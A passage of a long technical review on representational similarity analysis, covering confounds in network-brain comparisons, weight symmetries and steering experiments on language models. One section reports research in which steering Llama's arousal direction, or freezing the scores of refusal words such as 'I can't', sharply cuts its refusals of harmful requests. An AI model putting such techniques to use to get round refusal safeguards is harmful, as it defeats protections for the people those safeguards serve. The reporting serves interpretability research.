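In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) argue that a mechanism represents something only if it can evaluate the information it uses, for example by checking whether two sources agree. A typewriter responds reliably to every keystroke, but the meaning of the words has no effect on what it does. They conclude that RSA alone can't fully characterize a representational mechanism. Their requirement seems too strong for the claim that a network implements a psychological space, though, because a network could use the distances between colors to sort them without being able to detect its own mistakes.

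### Which correspondence does a language model use?

Success relevance is the harder question for models trained only on text. Even if a model's activations match people's color space and later layers respond to the distances, its success might depend on a match between those activations and the statistics of color words. The match with people's color space would then be a side effect.

Williams proposes to separate the two by experiment. To apply this to color, a researcher would shift a layer's geometry slightly toward people's similarity ratings, then separately toward the word statistics, and see which change improves the model's performance more. This works only if the two structures differ somewhere, as they may for red and green.

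The researcher also has to know what counts as good performance. Williams, again following Shea, argues that a system's task is whatever its history selected for. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard about it. A model trained only to predict the next word would succeed by answering "Warsaw", because people would still write that. A model trained with human ratings to give correct answers would fail if it gave the same answer. The experiment should therefore measure how well the first kind of model predicts text and how accurately the second kind answers.

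A model trained only to predict text might still use the actual similarities among colors, because they could help it predict what people write. Neither its training nor its RSA score establishes whether it does. Williams finds only suggestive evidence so far, from experiments on capitals and the locations of cities.

### Realizing the space

The most literal meaning of "implements" is the one in which a chip implements a calculator. The voltages in the chip realize numbers, and a change in the voltages changes the result as arithmetic requires. A layer would realize a psychological space in this sense if there were a mapping φ from activation patterns to points in the space such that

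φ(T(a)) = t(φ(a)),

where a is an activation pattern, T is a change that a researcher makes to it, and t is the corresponding movement in the psychological space. The network's judgments should then change as the movement predicts.

If a researcher changes the network's pattern for red so that red moves halfway to orange on the earlier map of four colors, from (2, 0) to (1, 0), its distance from blue should rise from 5.2 to 5.6 and its distance from green should fall from 5.4 to 5.1. If the network can rate similarity, it should then rate red as less similar to blue and more similar to green. If its ratings don't change, or change in the wrong direction, the layer doesn't implement the space, however high its RSA score is.

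The network and the observers are separate systems, so changing the network doesn't change how red looks to people. A network can therefore realize only a space of its own, which its judgments or generalizations reveal. The researcher needs evidence that the network's activations realize this space, and separate evidence that the space has the same structure as people's. The link between the activations and the network's own judgments can be weak, as it was for the language models that made forced choices about nouns.

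### Does a match reveal a mechanism?

Kieval accepts that RSA ignores most of what happens inside a network or a brain, and argues that this is what makes it useful. Kieval compares this to computer chess, where we could in principle predict a game between two programs from the color of every pixel on the screen, but it's far more efficient to think in terms of knights and rooks. Kieval calls such a description a causal pattern if it predicts well with less effort than the full details would take, and still holds when those details are slightly different. Scientists often have to idealize to find these patterns, as physicists do when they assume a surface without friction.

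On this view, an RDM is an idealized description of a causal pattern, and RSA tests whether a network and a brain region share that pattern. If they do, researchers can experiment on the network and draw conclusions about the brain. Kieval's main example is a 2014 study by Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, which compared 37 computational models with activity in the inferior temporal cortex of humans and monkeys. A network trained to recognize objects was better than models designed to imitate the visual system at predicting how brain activity grouped the objects. Kieval's explanation is that systems that have to solve similar tasks tend to develop the same patterns.

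Grujičić argues that we can't infer shared causal patterns from matching geometries. A mechanistic explanation requires the model's parts to map onto parts of the brain, and the dependencies among the model's parts to map onto causal relations. RSA doesn't determine which parts those are. Euclidean distance treats the overall strength of a response as part of the code and correlation distance does not, but a later brain area either uses that strength or ignores it.

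A study by Ramírez and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They recorded activity in a face-selective region of the human brain while people saw faces turned to five different angles. One hypothesis was that each neuron prefers a single view. Another was that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as faces turned 45 degrees to the left and to the right. The single-view hypothesis fit the data better under correlation distance, but the two hypotheses fit equally well under Euclidean distance.

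Grujičić also doubts that current image networks explain even how the brain could recognize objects. A useful model of that kind narrows down the possibilities. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model, for example, people merely prefer not to be in the minority, and this is enough to produce segregated neighborhoods. An image network trained with few biological constraints doesn't narrow the possibilities, because the mechanism it seems to support depends on the distance measure.

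Kieval acknowledges that the choice of voxels can change an RDM. In one brain-imaging study, the separation between faces and bodies almost disappeared from the RDM when the researchers included 10,000 voxels instead of a smaller, more responsive set. Kieval considers such choices legitimate if theory and evidence support them, since scientists always have to decide which pattern to study.

This is a reasonable defense of idealization, but a match between two systems can only suggest that they share a causal pattern. By Kieval's own definition, a causal pattern must survive small changes to the system, and an ordinary RSA study changes only the stimuli. Confirming that the pattern is shared requires an experiment that alters the systems. Grujičić calls intervention on the neural activity the gold standard and suggests an easier check to start with. If a distance measure captures something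 relevant to recognition, networks that are similar by that measure should also make similar errors.

The problem is worse when the reference RDM comes from people's judgments. A researcher can compare the activity of a network's units with that of neurons in a brain region, but similarity ratings have no comparable parts. Even a perfect match therefore doesn't show how people produce the ratings.

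### Similarity spaces and conscious experience

Some philosophers and neuroscientists connect similarity spaces to the quality of conscious experience. Fleming and Shea, in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, describe the "quality space hypothesis", which holds that the way red looks includes its being more like orange than like green. In its modest version, people experience only the relations between things they are currently experiencing, such as two colors in the same scene. In the stronger version, the whole space affects each experience, even the parts the person isn't using. If that is right, an animal whose only possible experience was one flash of light couldn't see the flash as red, or as any other color.

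Structuralists go further. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* defends the view that relations of similarity and difference are enough to identify each type of experience, and that the structure of experience maps systematically onto a structure in the brain. Kleiner counts Lyre's 2022 work as part of the same movement, neurophenomenal structuralism. If relations determine what red is like, it may seem to follow that a network with the right distances experiences red.

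A network whose activation space has the geometry of people's color space doesn't necessarily experience color. A spreadsheet with the coordinates of an MDS map has that geometry too, and nobody thinks it experiences color. A similarity space could at most determine what an experience is like if there is one. What makes a state conscious is a separate question, and Fleming and Shea consider theories on which the answer is activity within the sensory areas, the broadcasting of information across the brain, or a further process that monitors perception. They regard color geometry as evidence that V4, and not V1, is part of the basis of color experience. But that inference is only about where in the brain color experience arises in people, who we already know have it.

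Identifying experiences by their relations alone also requires that no two points in the space have the same relations. Kleiner states this as a symmetry condition, that no exchange of points leaves every relation unchanged. A perfect circle of hues fails this condition, and though the full color space may be irregular enough to pass, most spaces that scientists use are not.

Kleiner objects that a structure-preserving map presupposes a structure on each side and explains neither. This objection is especially strong for networks. Researchers can construct the structure of human experience from reports and similarity judgments, then look for a match in the brain. With a network, they have the structure of its activations but no independent description of its experiences, if it has any, to compare that structure with.

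## How different features can produce the same geometry

Even a score well above chance can come from two systems that respond to completely different features. Dujmović and colleagues give the example of one system that responds only to how glossy an object's surface is and another that responds only to its shape. Suppose the systems give these invented values, from 0 to 10, to four objects:

| Object | Gloss | Roundness |
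|---|---|---|
| Light bulb | 10 | 8 |
| Balloon | 9 | 10 |
| Dog | 2 | 3 |
| Broom | 0 | 0 |

The first system puts the light bulb 1 unit from the balloon and 8 from the dog, while the second puts it 2 units from the balloon and 5 from the dog. Over all six pairs, the two systems' distances have a Pearson correlation of 0.89, although the first system ignores shape and the second ignores gloss.

For these four objects, gloss and shape are a second-order confound, meaning they are different features whose pairwise distances happen to agree. The correlation depends only on these distances, so it would still be 0.89 if we reversed the gloss scale and the round objects were the dull ones.

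The correlation drops to −0.5, although neither system has changed, if the objects are instead a billiard ball (glossy and round), a tennis ball (dull and round), a steel knitting needle (glossy and thin) and the broom (dull and thin), and each property has a value of either 0 or 10. It is negative because any two of these objects that match in one property differ in the other. With five objects of each of the four kinds, it would be −0.06.

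Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement a mimic effect and the dependence of the score on the stimuli a modulation effect. They demonstrate both in four studies.

### Two functions that agree on one dataset

In the first study, each object is just a point x with two coordinates, and two known functions determine how similar any two objects are:

κ₁(x, y) = e^(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

κ₂(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

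The first depends only on the Euclidean distance between the points, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as that distance grows. The second, the cosine, depends only on the angle between their vectors.

One dataset stands for birds and bicycles, with 50 points scattered around (1, 8) and 50 around (8, 1). The two centers are 9.9 units apart and differ in direction by 76 degrees. Points from different clusters are therefore far apart by either measure, and the two similarity tables are highly correlated. The other dataset stands for dogs and airplanes, with clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centers are also 9.9 units apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so the correlation between the two tables is low.

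Since both functions are known exactly, measurement noise can't explain the difference between the two datasets. But Dujmović and colleagues chose the functions and the clusters to produce this result, so the study doesn't show that such a result is likely with real images and networks.

### Networks that rely on a pixel or a patch

The other three studies use versions of the image classifier VGG-16. In each, Dujmović and colleagues trained one network on ordinary photographs and others on photographs with an added mark whose position gave away the category. They then compared the networks' RDMs with a reference RDM:

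| Reference | Images | Mark | Score when the marks' positions fit the reference or the category hierarchy | Score for other positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 50 from 10 categories | One pixel | Near the noise ceiling | Much lower |
| Monkey IT cortex | 3,200 from 8 categories | 5 × 5 pixels | Same as an ordinary network's | Significantly lower |
| Human IT cortex | 92 from 6 categories | One pixel | Same as an ordinary network's | Significantly lower |

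A search program looked for ten pixel positions, one per category, whose distances from each other resembled an ordinary network's distances between the categories. It tried random sets of positions, kept those whose distances had a rank correlation above 0.70 with the network's, and adjusted them until the correlation exceeded 0.90. Networks trained on photographs marked with their category's pixel classified them perfectly but were near chance when the pixel was missing, so they had learned to rely on it. The ordinary network did equally well with and without the pixel.

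With the pixels in these positions, the two kinds of network matched about as closely as two ordinary networks do. This is probably because a convolutional layer preserves spatial layout, so pixels that are close together produce similar activations. When the positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances, the score was much lower, even though the pixel still predicted the category perfectly. A shortcut therefore produces a high score only if its distances resemble those in the reference.

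The choice of images made a high score easier to get. For each of the ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues used the five photographs that produced the most typical activations. Of the 1,225 pairs, 1,125 combined photographs from different categories, so the score mostly measures how the categories are arranged.

For the monkey comparison, they used recordings from two macaques and fitted the positions of a small white patch to the distances in the monkeys' IT cortex. They trained the patch networks from scratch so that object features from earlier training could not explain the match. A network that relied on the patch matched the monkeys' RDM as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs. The main analysis compared only the 28 distances between category averages, but the full table of 3,200 images gave similar results.

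However, the monkeys never saw the patch, and the positions had been fitted to their data. The result shows that completely different features can produce the same score, but not that this happens by accident.

For the comparison with human IT cortex, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels by hand, following the hierarchy of the categories, rather than using the brain data. In one of five arrangements, the pixels for inanimate objects were near the top of the image and those for animate objects were near the bottom. Among the animate ones, human faces and bodies were on the left, animal faces and bodies were on the right, and the faces were closer to each other than to the bodies. This arrangement was enough to match the human RDM as well as an ordinary network did.

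Any feature that follows the category hierarchy could have the same effect, and real features often follow it. Dogs resemble cats more than airplanes in shape, but also in color and texture. Texture is a serious candidate. *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, points out that many image networks classify objects largely by texture, whereas people rely mainly on shape. Yet RDMs from such networks match those from the visual cortex.

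Dujmović and colleagues conclude that inferring a shared mechanism from a high score is probably, not just possibly, an error. This conclusion goes further than their evidence. They acknowledge that their studies can't establish whether a confound explains any published match. In both cortex studies, they also compared the marked networks with an ordinary network, not with the noise ceiling. A network that relies on a pixel can therefore score as high as an ordinary network and still fall far below the noise ceiling.

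### When the reference is a set of judgments

None of these studies used similarity judgments, but the last one's finding probably extends to such judgments, because they also follow a category hierarchy. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017) analyzed how the 16 observers in the study by Mur and colleagues had judged 92 images. When asked afterwards, 15 of the 16 said they had used categories to arrange the images. A network that relied on hierarchically placed pixels would probably match such judgments quite well.

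The pixel is an extreme case, though, because only the networks' images contained it. People usually judge the same photographs that the network processes, so a confound has to be something in those photographs, such as texture, color or background. If people use it too, it is a feature they share with the network rather than a confound.

When the reference is a set of judgments, the main danger of a second-order confound is that the match won't extend to new items, because the implementation claim is about people's space, not about the steps by which they arrive at their ratings. The pixel network might have roughly the distances that people report for the 92 marked images. But it can't place an unmarked photograph of a cat in that space, as people can, because without the pixel it has no information about what the image shows.

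Judgments have an advantage over brain recordings because researchers can ask people to rate a single property, as Gamba and colleagues did with shape and color. Without such ratings, if items that are similar in gloss are also similar in shape, the researcher doesn't know which property the network responds to or which one people used.

### Shared variation that doesn't matter for the task

Two systems can also have similar geometries because they share a feature that is irrelevant to the task the researcher is interested in. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, therefore propose a measure that considers only the information needed to tell categories apart. To compare two systems on cars and chairs, for example, the method does the following:

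1. It reduces each system's activations to 25 dimensions and finds the direction that best separates cars from chairs.
2. It records each image's position along that direction, which is the decision variable. A car with a position close to the chairs is one that the system could easily mistake for a chair.
3. It correlates the two systems' positions separately for cars and for chairs, corrects for noise, and averages the results over all pairs of categories.

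A high decision variable correlation (DVC) means that the same cars are the most chairlike for both systems. The method correlates images within a category, so separating cars from chairs does not by itself raise the DVC.

Qian and colleagues simulated two systems whose decision variables agreed to a fixed degree, then added fluctuations that both systems shared but that were irrelevant to the task. As these fluctuations grew, they soon dominated the RSA score, while the DVC hardly changed.

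A simple case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each system has one feature that matters for the task, and the two features are unrelated. Both systems also encode brightness, which is irrelevant. If all the values are normally distributed and the standard deviation of brightness is k times that of the other features, the systems' squared Euclidean distances have a correlation of

r = k⁴ / (1 + k⁴).

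The correlation is 0.5 when brightness varies as much as the other features and 0.94 when it varies twice as much, even though the systems share no features that matter for the task.

The effect seems to have been less severe in real recordings. Qian and colleagues used data from two monkeys, whose DVC with each other was about 0.57. For 43 image classifiers, the average DVC with the monkeys was 0.29, and it was lower for the more accurate networks. RSA scores on the same data were positively correlated with DVC, and RSA on the categories also declined with accuracy. So irrelevant variation didn't change the conclusion from RSA here. Simple features can affect DVC too, since the raw pixels of the images had a DVC of 0.15 with one monkey and 0.20 with the other.

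It's harder to say which features are irrelevant to similarity judgments, because DVC requires a task with correct answers and a similarity rating has none. If people's ratings reflect brightness, brightness belongs in their psychological space. But one feature with a large variance can still hide disagreement about all the others, and in a varied set of photographs that feature is often the category.

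A dominant feature can also make similar systems look different. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared networks that computed whether a sum was odd or even with networks that computed only simple linear features. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums on two sets of features were less similar to each other, as measured by RSA, than each was to a network that computed only the simple features.

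### Two defenses of RSA

One reply to the pixel studies is that category structure is part of the psychological space, so it should count in a network's favor. The results of Jozwik and colleagues support this. They had people list visual features of the 92 images, such as "eye", and categories, such as "animal". Other people checked the labels and the researchers merged overlapping ones, which left 120 visual features and 114 categories. The researchers then fitted weights to people's similarity judgments of some images and used them to predict the judgments of others. The categories predicted the judgments significantly better than any layer of the two image networks they tested.

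Subtracting all category structure as if it were an error would therefore be a mistake. But the space contains more than categories, because most observers said they used shape and color to arrange images within a category. A network with the right categories could still get these finer distances wrong. A network that recognizes animals only by a pixel doesn't have the right categories in any useful sense.

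On a view like Churchland's, which ties content to relations within the space, two systems with the same geometry have similar representations by definition, whichever features produced it. In 2022, Dujmović and colleagues wrote that their results were no problem for people who hold this view. By 2023 they had added that the results should still matter to them, because the similarity between two geometries can change with the stimuli. They are right, since two systems that match on light bulbs and dogs but not on knitting needles don't have the same space.

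The other defense is that RSA was designed to compare several models rather than certify one, so a researcher needs to know only which model scores highest. Dujmović and colleagues partly agreed in 2022, arguing that RSA is a useful benchmark for rejecting models but can mislead researchers who use it to select one. In their comparison with human IT cortex, the ordinary network and the pixel network would have tied for first.

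Comparing models helps only if the evaluation can identify the right one. In Avitan and Golan's test, the evaluation often did not identify the right model, partly because they had fitted flexible weights.

Rejecting a layer for its low score isn't entirely safe either, because the layer may still contain the features behind people's similarity judgments. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found equally good codes for symmetrical stimuli, ranging from ones that keep the features separate to ones that mix them as much as possible.

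### Separating the candidate features

The most direct remedy is to choose items that are alike in one candidate feature but not in another, such as the billiard ball and the knitting needle. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), a workshop version of the pixel studies, Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers will have to manipulate images to remove such confounds. If people's judgments of the new items follow shape and the network's distances follow gloss, the score will fall.

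*Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) applies the same logic to a different method, in which networks predict neural activity directly. The monkey recordings suit such an experiment because the images show objects on random backgrounds, so researchers can separate the effects of object and background. Malhotra and Bowers conclude that prediction accuracy is not a good measure of alignment.

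A researcher can also use the models to choose the items. Golan and colleagues created "controversial stimuli", images for which different models make conflicting predictions. These images distinguish between the models efficiently, but they can't reveal a confound that affects all the models.

Stimulus design in general has this weakness, because researchers can only separate features they have thought of. Crossing ten features with two values each requires 1,024 kinds of item, which form 523,776 pairs, and a photograph has far more than ten features. Artificial items make the crossing easier, but people may judge them differently from everyday objects.

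### Testing within categories

If the category hierarchy produces most of the match, most of the match should disappear when all the items come from a single category. For a competition in 2026, entrants had to choose 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models disagreed as much as possible, as measured by CKA. *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* explains that choosing strange and varied images is the wrong strategy because, when images come from several categories, the differences between categories dominate the similarity tables, and all competent classifiers agree on those differences. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a winning entry, reports that the models disagree when all the images show dog breeds.

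Networks can also agree with human judgments about broad groups of objects but not about individual objects. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) compares networks with the THINGS judgments by matching objects without using their labels. Networks based on CLIP were best at matching individual objects with their counterparts in the human data. Self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels or captions, did so only at chance level. Their modest agreement with people came from broad clusters of objects that resembled the human ones.

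When a set has many categories, few pairs test the finer distances within a category. The monkey study had 400 images in each of eight categories, so only about one pair in eight came from the same category. But distances within a category are smaller, so noise in the ratings matters more and the noise ceiling is lower. Testing within categories can also introduce new confounds if, for example, small dog breeds also tend to have the longest fur.

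### Competing RDMs and partial correlation

Instead of changing the items, a researcher can build an RDM for each rival explanation and compare it with the judgments. The rival RDM might contain differences in brightness, ratings of gloss alone, or a 0 for two items from the same category and a 1 for all other pairs. A partial correlation then estimates how much agreement remains when the rival is held constant:

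r(P,N | C) = [r(P,N) − r(P,C) r(N,C)] / √{[1 − r(P,C)²] [1 − r(N,C)²]},

where P, N and C are the RDMs of people, the network and the categories. Suppose people's RDM correlates at 0.60 with the network's and at 0.70 with the category RDM, and the network's correlates at 0.80 with the category RDM. The partial correlation is (0.60 − 0.56) / 0.43, or about 0.09. Nearly all of the apparent match could be due to the categories.

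The calculation removes only what the rival RDM contains. In an RDM with just 0s and 1s, a cat is as different from a dog as it is from an airplane, so removing that RDM's contribution would leave much of the hierarchy in place, including the structure that the hand-placed pixels relied on. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that can completely eliminate unknown confounds in natural images.

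A partial correlation can also remove too much. If people and the network both respond to shape, and gloss is correlated with shape, holding gloss constant will remove part of a real match. In the first example, the gloss and shape distances share 79 percent of their variance, so only 21 percent of the variance in either can distinguish them. When two features overlap this much, adding items in which they are less correlated is more useful than further statistical analysis.

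### New stimulus sets

Dujmović and colleagues recommended in 2022 that researchers demand high scores on sets of stimuli that differ widely before drawing strong conclusions. They cite Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, who found that a well-known match between the layers of image networks and the stages of the human visual system did not hold for some natural and artificial images. A match that holds across very different stimuli is harder to attribute to an accidental confound.

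How strong a test a new set of images provides depends on how it differs from the old set. In almost every collection of photographs, light bulbs are glossy and round, and animals resemble each other in many ways at once. A thousand new everyday photographs could therefore have the same confound. A smaller set that breaks the usual pattern, such as one with dull light bulbs and glossy brooms, is a better test.

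A lower score on the new set doesn't always mean the network has failed, because people may weight features differently when the items change. The researcher therefore needs new judgments and a new noise ceiling for each set. Asking people to rate some of the same pairs in both sets would help distinguish a network failure from a change in the psychological space.

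## Whether the network uses the geometry it shows

A match between activation distances and similarity judgments, even across very different stimuli, doesn't show that the network uses those distances. The later layers might not depend on them, or the network might produce the same outputs just as well from quite different distances.

### The same outputs from different distances

The clearest example is a two-layer linear network, whose output is

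y = W₂W₁x,

where x is the input, W₁ contains the weights into the hidden layer, and W₂ contains the weights from the hidden layer to the output. The hidden activations are h = W₁x. We can take any invertible matrix Q and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output is then

W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x,

the same as before for every input. But the hidden activations are now Qh, and unless Q only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales them, their relative distances change.

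In an earlier example, a layer placed red at (0, 0), orange at (3, 0), green at (3, 4) and blue at (0, 4), and its distances had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with people's ratings. Let Q stretch the first axis by 4. Orange moves to (12, 0) and green to (12, 4), so red's distance from orange grows from 3 to 12 while its distance from blue stays at 4. The correlation falls to 0.48. If an output unit had a weight of 1 on the first axis, that weight becomes 1/4 to compensate, and orange still contributes 12 × 1/4 = 3 to the unit.

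A Q that also tilts the axes can distort the distances more. It could move orange to (5, 0), blue to (4, 1) and green to (9, 1). Orange and blue, which people find the least similar, would then be the closest pair in the layer, and the correlation would be −0.38, even though the output would be the same.

Most networks aren't linear, but the simple stretch also works with ReLU units, because multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Tilting the axes generally doesn't work with ReLU units.

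Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, described all the weights with which a two-layer linear network can reach the lowest possible training error. They distinguished four families, depending on what else the weights minimize. "Size" here means the sum of squared entries:

| Family | What it also minimizes | RDM for the training items |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost any |
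| Least-squares | Size of the product W₂W₁ | Almost any |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden activations and output weights | Only one |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of both sets of weights | Only one |

To show how free the first two families are, Braun and colleagues took a network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy and chose weights that arranged its hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. The network still gave the right answers. When they randomly varied the weights of such networks while keeping the outputs the same, the RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably.

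In the last two families, the scores stayed constant because the training data determine the RDM. But the two families have different RDMs. In the hierarchy task, one family's RDM reflected only the hierarchy, while the other's also reflected similarities among the inputs. So two networks can compute the same function, each with a fixed geometry, and still not match perfectly.

Linear regression has the same problem. How well it predicted one network's activations from another's depended mainly on which families the two networks belonged to, rather than on whether they computed the same function.

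### Why noise in the weights matters

Braun and colleagues prove that these linear networks can generalize well without a sensible geometry, since a network whose weights give the lowest possible error on a second dataset can still have almost any RDM. Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't restrict the RDM either, because the extra error from such noise is proportional to the size of W₂W₁, and Q cancels out of that product.

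Noise in the weights has a different effect. A random error in an output weight is multiplied by the activity of the hidden unit it comes from, so large activations make it worse. An error in an input weight passes through the output weights, so large output weights make it worse. For suitably scaled noise, the expected error therefore grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains all the training inputs. Q doesn't cancel here because it changes the two terms separately.

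In the color example, the squared activations along the first axis add up to 3² + 3² = 18. Suppose the squared output weights on that axis also add up to 18. Stretching the axis by s divides those weights by s, so the axis contributes

18s² + 18/s²

to the sum. This is 36 if s is 1 and about 289 if s is 4. Any stretching or shrinking makes the sum larger, so there is a best length for the axis. That length depends on the inputs and the outputs the task requires, not on people's similarity ratings.

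Simulations with ReLU networks gave similar results. Braun and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits, then rescaled units, duplicated them, or added units that did not contribute to the output. None of this changed the output, but the altered networks' errors increased faster than the originals' when the researchers added noise to the weights. Duplicating units made the networks less sensitive to noise than the other changes did, because the duplicates' errors partly averaged out.

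A high RSA score doesn't show that a network's outputs require the distances found in people's similarity judgments, because another network could produce the same outputs without them. But if independently trained networks repeatedly arrive at those distances, luck is a poor explanation. Something in training must favor them, plausibly pressure toward small weights. People and networks might then share a geometry because they face similar tasks and both need to tolerate noise. That would make the match meaningful, but the benefit of the geometry would be robustness, and the closeness of similar colors might still not be what makes later layers treat them alike.

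### Equally good codes for a circle

Symmetries in the stimuli can also leave the geometry undetermined. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth studied stimuli such as positions on a circle, where rotating the whole circle does not change the task.

Suppose four ReLU units encode hue, with preferred hues at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees on a circle. Each unit's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred hue, or zero if the cosine is negative. Four test hues at the same angles each activate a single unit, and every pair of activation vectors is 1.41 apart, so these distances don't suggest that the hues lie on a circle.

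If all the preferred hues turn by 45 degrees, each test hue activates two units at 0.71, and neighboring test hues share one active unit. Neighbors are now 1 apart, while opposite hues are still 1.41 apart, so the RDM shows the circle. Yet a linear readout can recover every hue exactly from either code. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that turning a code this way never affects performance on a task that respects the symmetry, provided the readout turns with it.

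The effect shrinks as the number of units grows. For units as broadly tuned as these, the similarity of two neighboring test hues can vary by

(2/n) tan(π/n)

when n is a multiple of four. That is 0.5 for four units but only about 0.02 for 16. A large layer isn't necessarily safe, though, because training can reduce the number of different units. In one simulation, 15 units gradually lined up along four directions, and the similarities kept drifting.

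Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect with images. They trained 1,000 autoencoders, which are networks that reproduce their input, on 180 rotated copies of a handwritten Japanese character. In the networks with 15 active units, the similarity between two copies 25 degrees apart depended on where the units' preferred angles fell (correlation 0.76), but the reconstruction error did not (correlation 0.03).

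Color probably leaves less of this freedom than a perfect circle does, because people's color space isn't perfectly symmetrical and tasks such as naming colors treat some hues differently from others, which removes the equivalence. But with a few evenly spaced hues and narrowly tuned units, a network that encodes hue well could still get a low score.

### What an ideal intervention would test

These results compare networks with different weights. Within a single trained network the output weights are fixed, so moving a hidden activation usually does change the output. A researcher can test whether it changes as people's space predicts:

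1. Recover the space from people's similarity judgments, and use some of the items to find the direction in a layer that corresponds to one of its axes.
2. While the network processes a new item, add a vector in that direction to its activations. This is called steering.
3. Before looking at the results, calculate from the map which of the network's similarity ratings and generalizations should rise and which should fall.
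4. Repeat the test with vectors of equal length in other directions.

If red is moved halfway to orange, as in the earlier example, the network should rate red as more similar to green than to blue, reversing its original judgment. If the prompt includes the statement that red berries are poisonous, the network should also start to treat green berries as more likely to be poisonous than blue ones. A general disturbance of the layer would be unlikely to produce both changes.

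A random direction is a weak control. In a layer with 4,096 units, it typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so steering along it has little effect on whatever the later layers respond to. A direction for another feature that the network uses is a stronger control. If the researcher is testing hue, for example, steering along lightness by the same amount should change the ratings differently.

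### Steering emotions

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, carried out part of this design with pleasantness (valence) and arousal. For each of 27 emotions, they averaged a language model's hidden states over texts expressing that emotion and subtracted the average for neutral texts. They asked the model to rate the emotion words on both scales, then used regression to find two perpendicular directions that fit its ratings.

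To check the valence and arousal directions in Llama 3.1-8B against human ratings, Sun and colleagues measured where 44,728 words fell along them. At the best layers, the words' positions correlated at 0.71 with people's valence ratings but only at 0.23 with their arousal ratings. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on the situation, which isolated words don't convey. The comparison used people's ratings of single words rather than their judgments of how similar two emotions are.

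Sun and colleagues then steered the model while it answered neutral prompts, and other programs scored the text on scales from 1 to 5. At full strength, steering toward pleasantness raised the valence score by 0.75, and steering the other way lowered it by 0.73. Steering toward high arousal raised the arousal score by 0.50, but steering toward low arousal lowered it by only 0.16. The two axes were not independent, since steering toward pleasantness also raised arousal by 0.49, almost as much as steering toward high arousal did. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the same link between valence and arousal that gives human ratings their V shape.

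Steering along the arousal direction also affected how often the model refused harmful requests. On one set of such requests, maximum steering toward higher arousal reduced refusals from 87 to 5 percent, while steering along nine random directions changed refusal rates by no more than 2 to 3 percentage points. But at that maximum strength, 29 to 71 percent of the outputs were no longer normal text, depending on the test. Moderate steering still lowered refusals from 86.5 to 59.5 percent.

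Sun and colleagues have a much simpler explanation for this effect than a similarity space. Steering directly changes the probabilities of words that distinguish refusals from compliant answers. For example, "I can't" appears in 77 percent of the model's refusals and in none of its compliant answers. When they froze the model's scores for 21 such words, refusals fell from 86.5 to 26 percent even without steering. Freezing the scores for 21 random words had no effect.

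The experiments show that valence and arousal directions influence what the model writes. But a direction can make certain words more likely even if no later step in the network depends on the distances between emotions. A more relevant test, which Sun and colleagues did not run, would shift anger toward low arousal and check whether the model then rates anger as more similar to sadness.

### The weekday circle

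Days and months have a known structure, so it is easier to predict what an intervention should do. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. The hidden states for the seven days formed a circle in calendar order. The researchers compared this circle with the calendar, not with similarity judgments.

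Engels and colleagues replaced one day's position on the circle with another's and set the rest of the hidden state to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. When they moved the state to many points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. This is strong evidence that the circle carries the information about which day the question mentions, but it doesn't establish that the models find the answer by moving around the circle.

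Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, uses a different method. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. To test this, they copied the part of the activations containing the result between prompts. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from month questions into addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 percent of the time.

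The model represented the sums 9 and 21 separately, although both lead to September and would be the same point on a circle of months. Feucht and colleagues also traced the calculation to 28 units in one layer, about 0.2 percent of that layer. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent. The 28 included all the units that mattered most for months and weekdays.

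The two studies are compatible if the model identifies August by its position on the circle and then looks up the number 8. Any arrangement of 12 distinguishable points would work for this lookup, so the model would be using the positions but not the distances between them. An RSA comparison with the calendar could give a nearly perfect score without showing whether the model uses those distances.

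The model does use circles for the addition, but they have periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of matching the calendar. On the circle with period 10, for example, numbers with the same last digit fall at the same point.

### Steering along a curve

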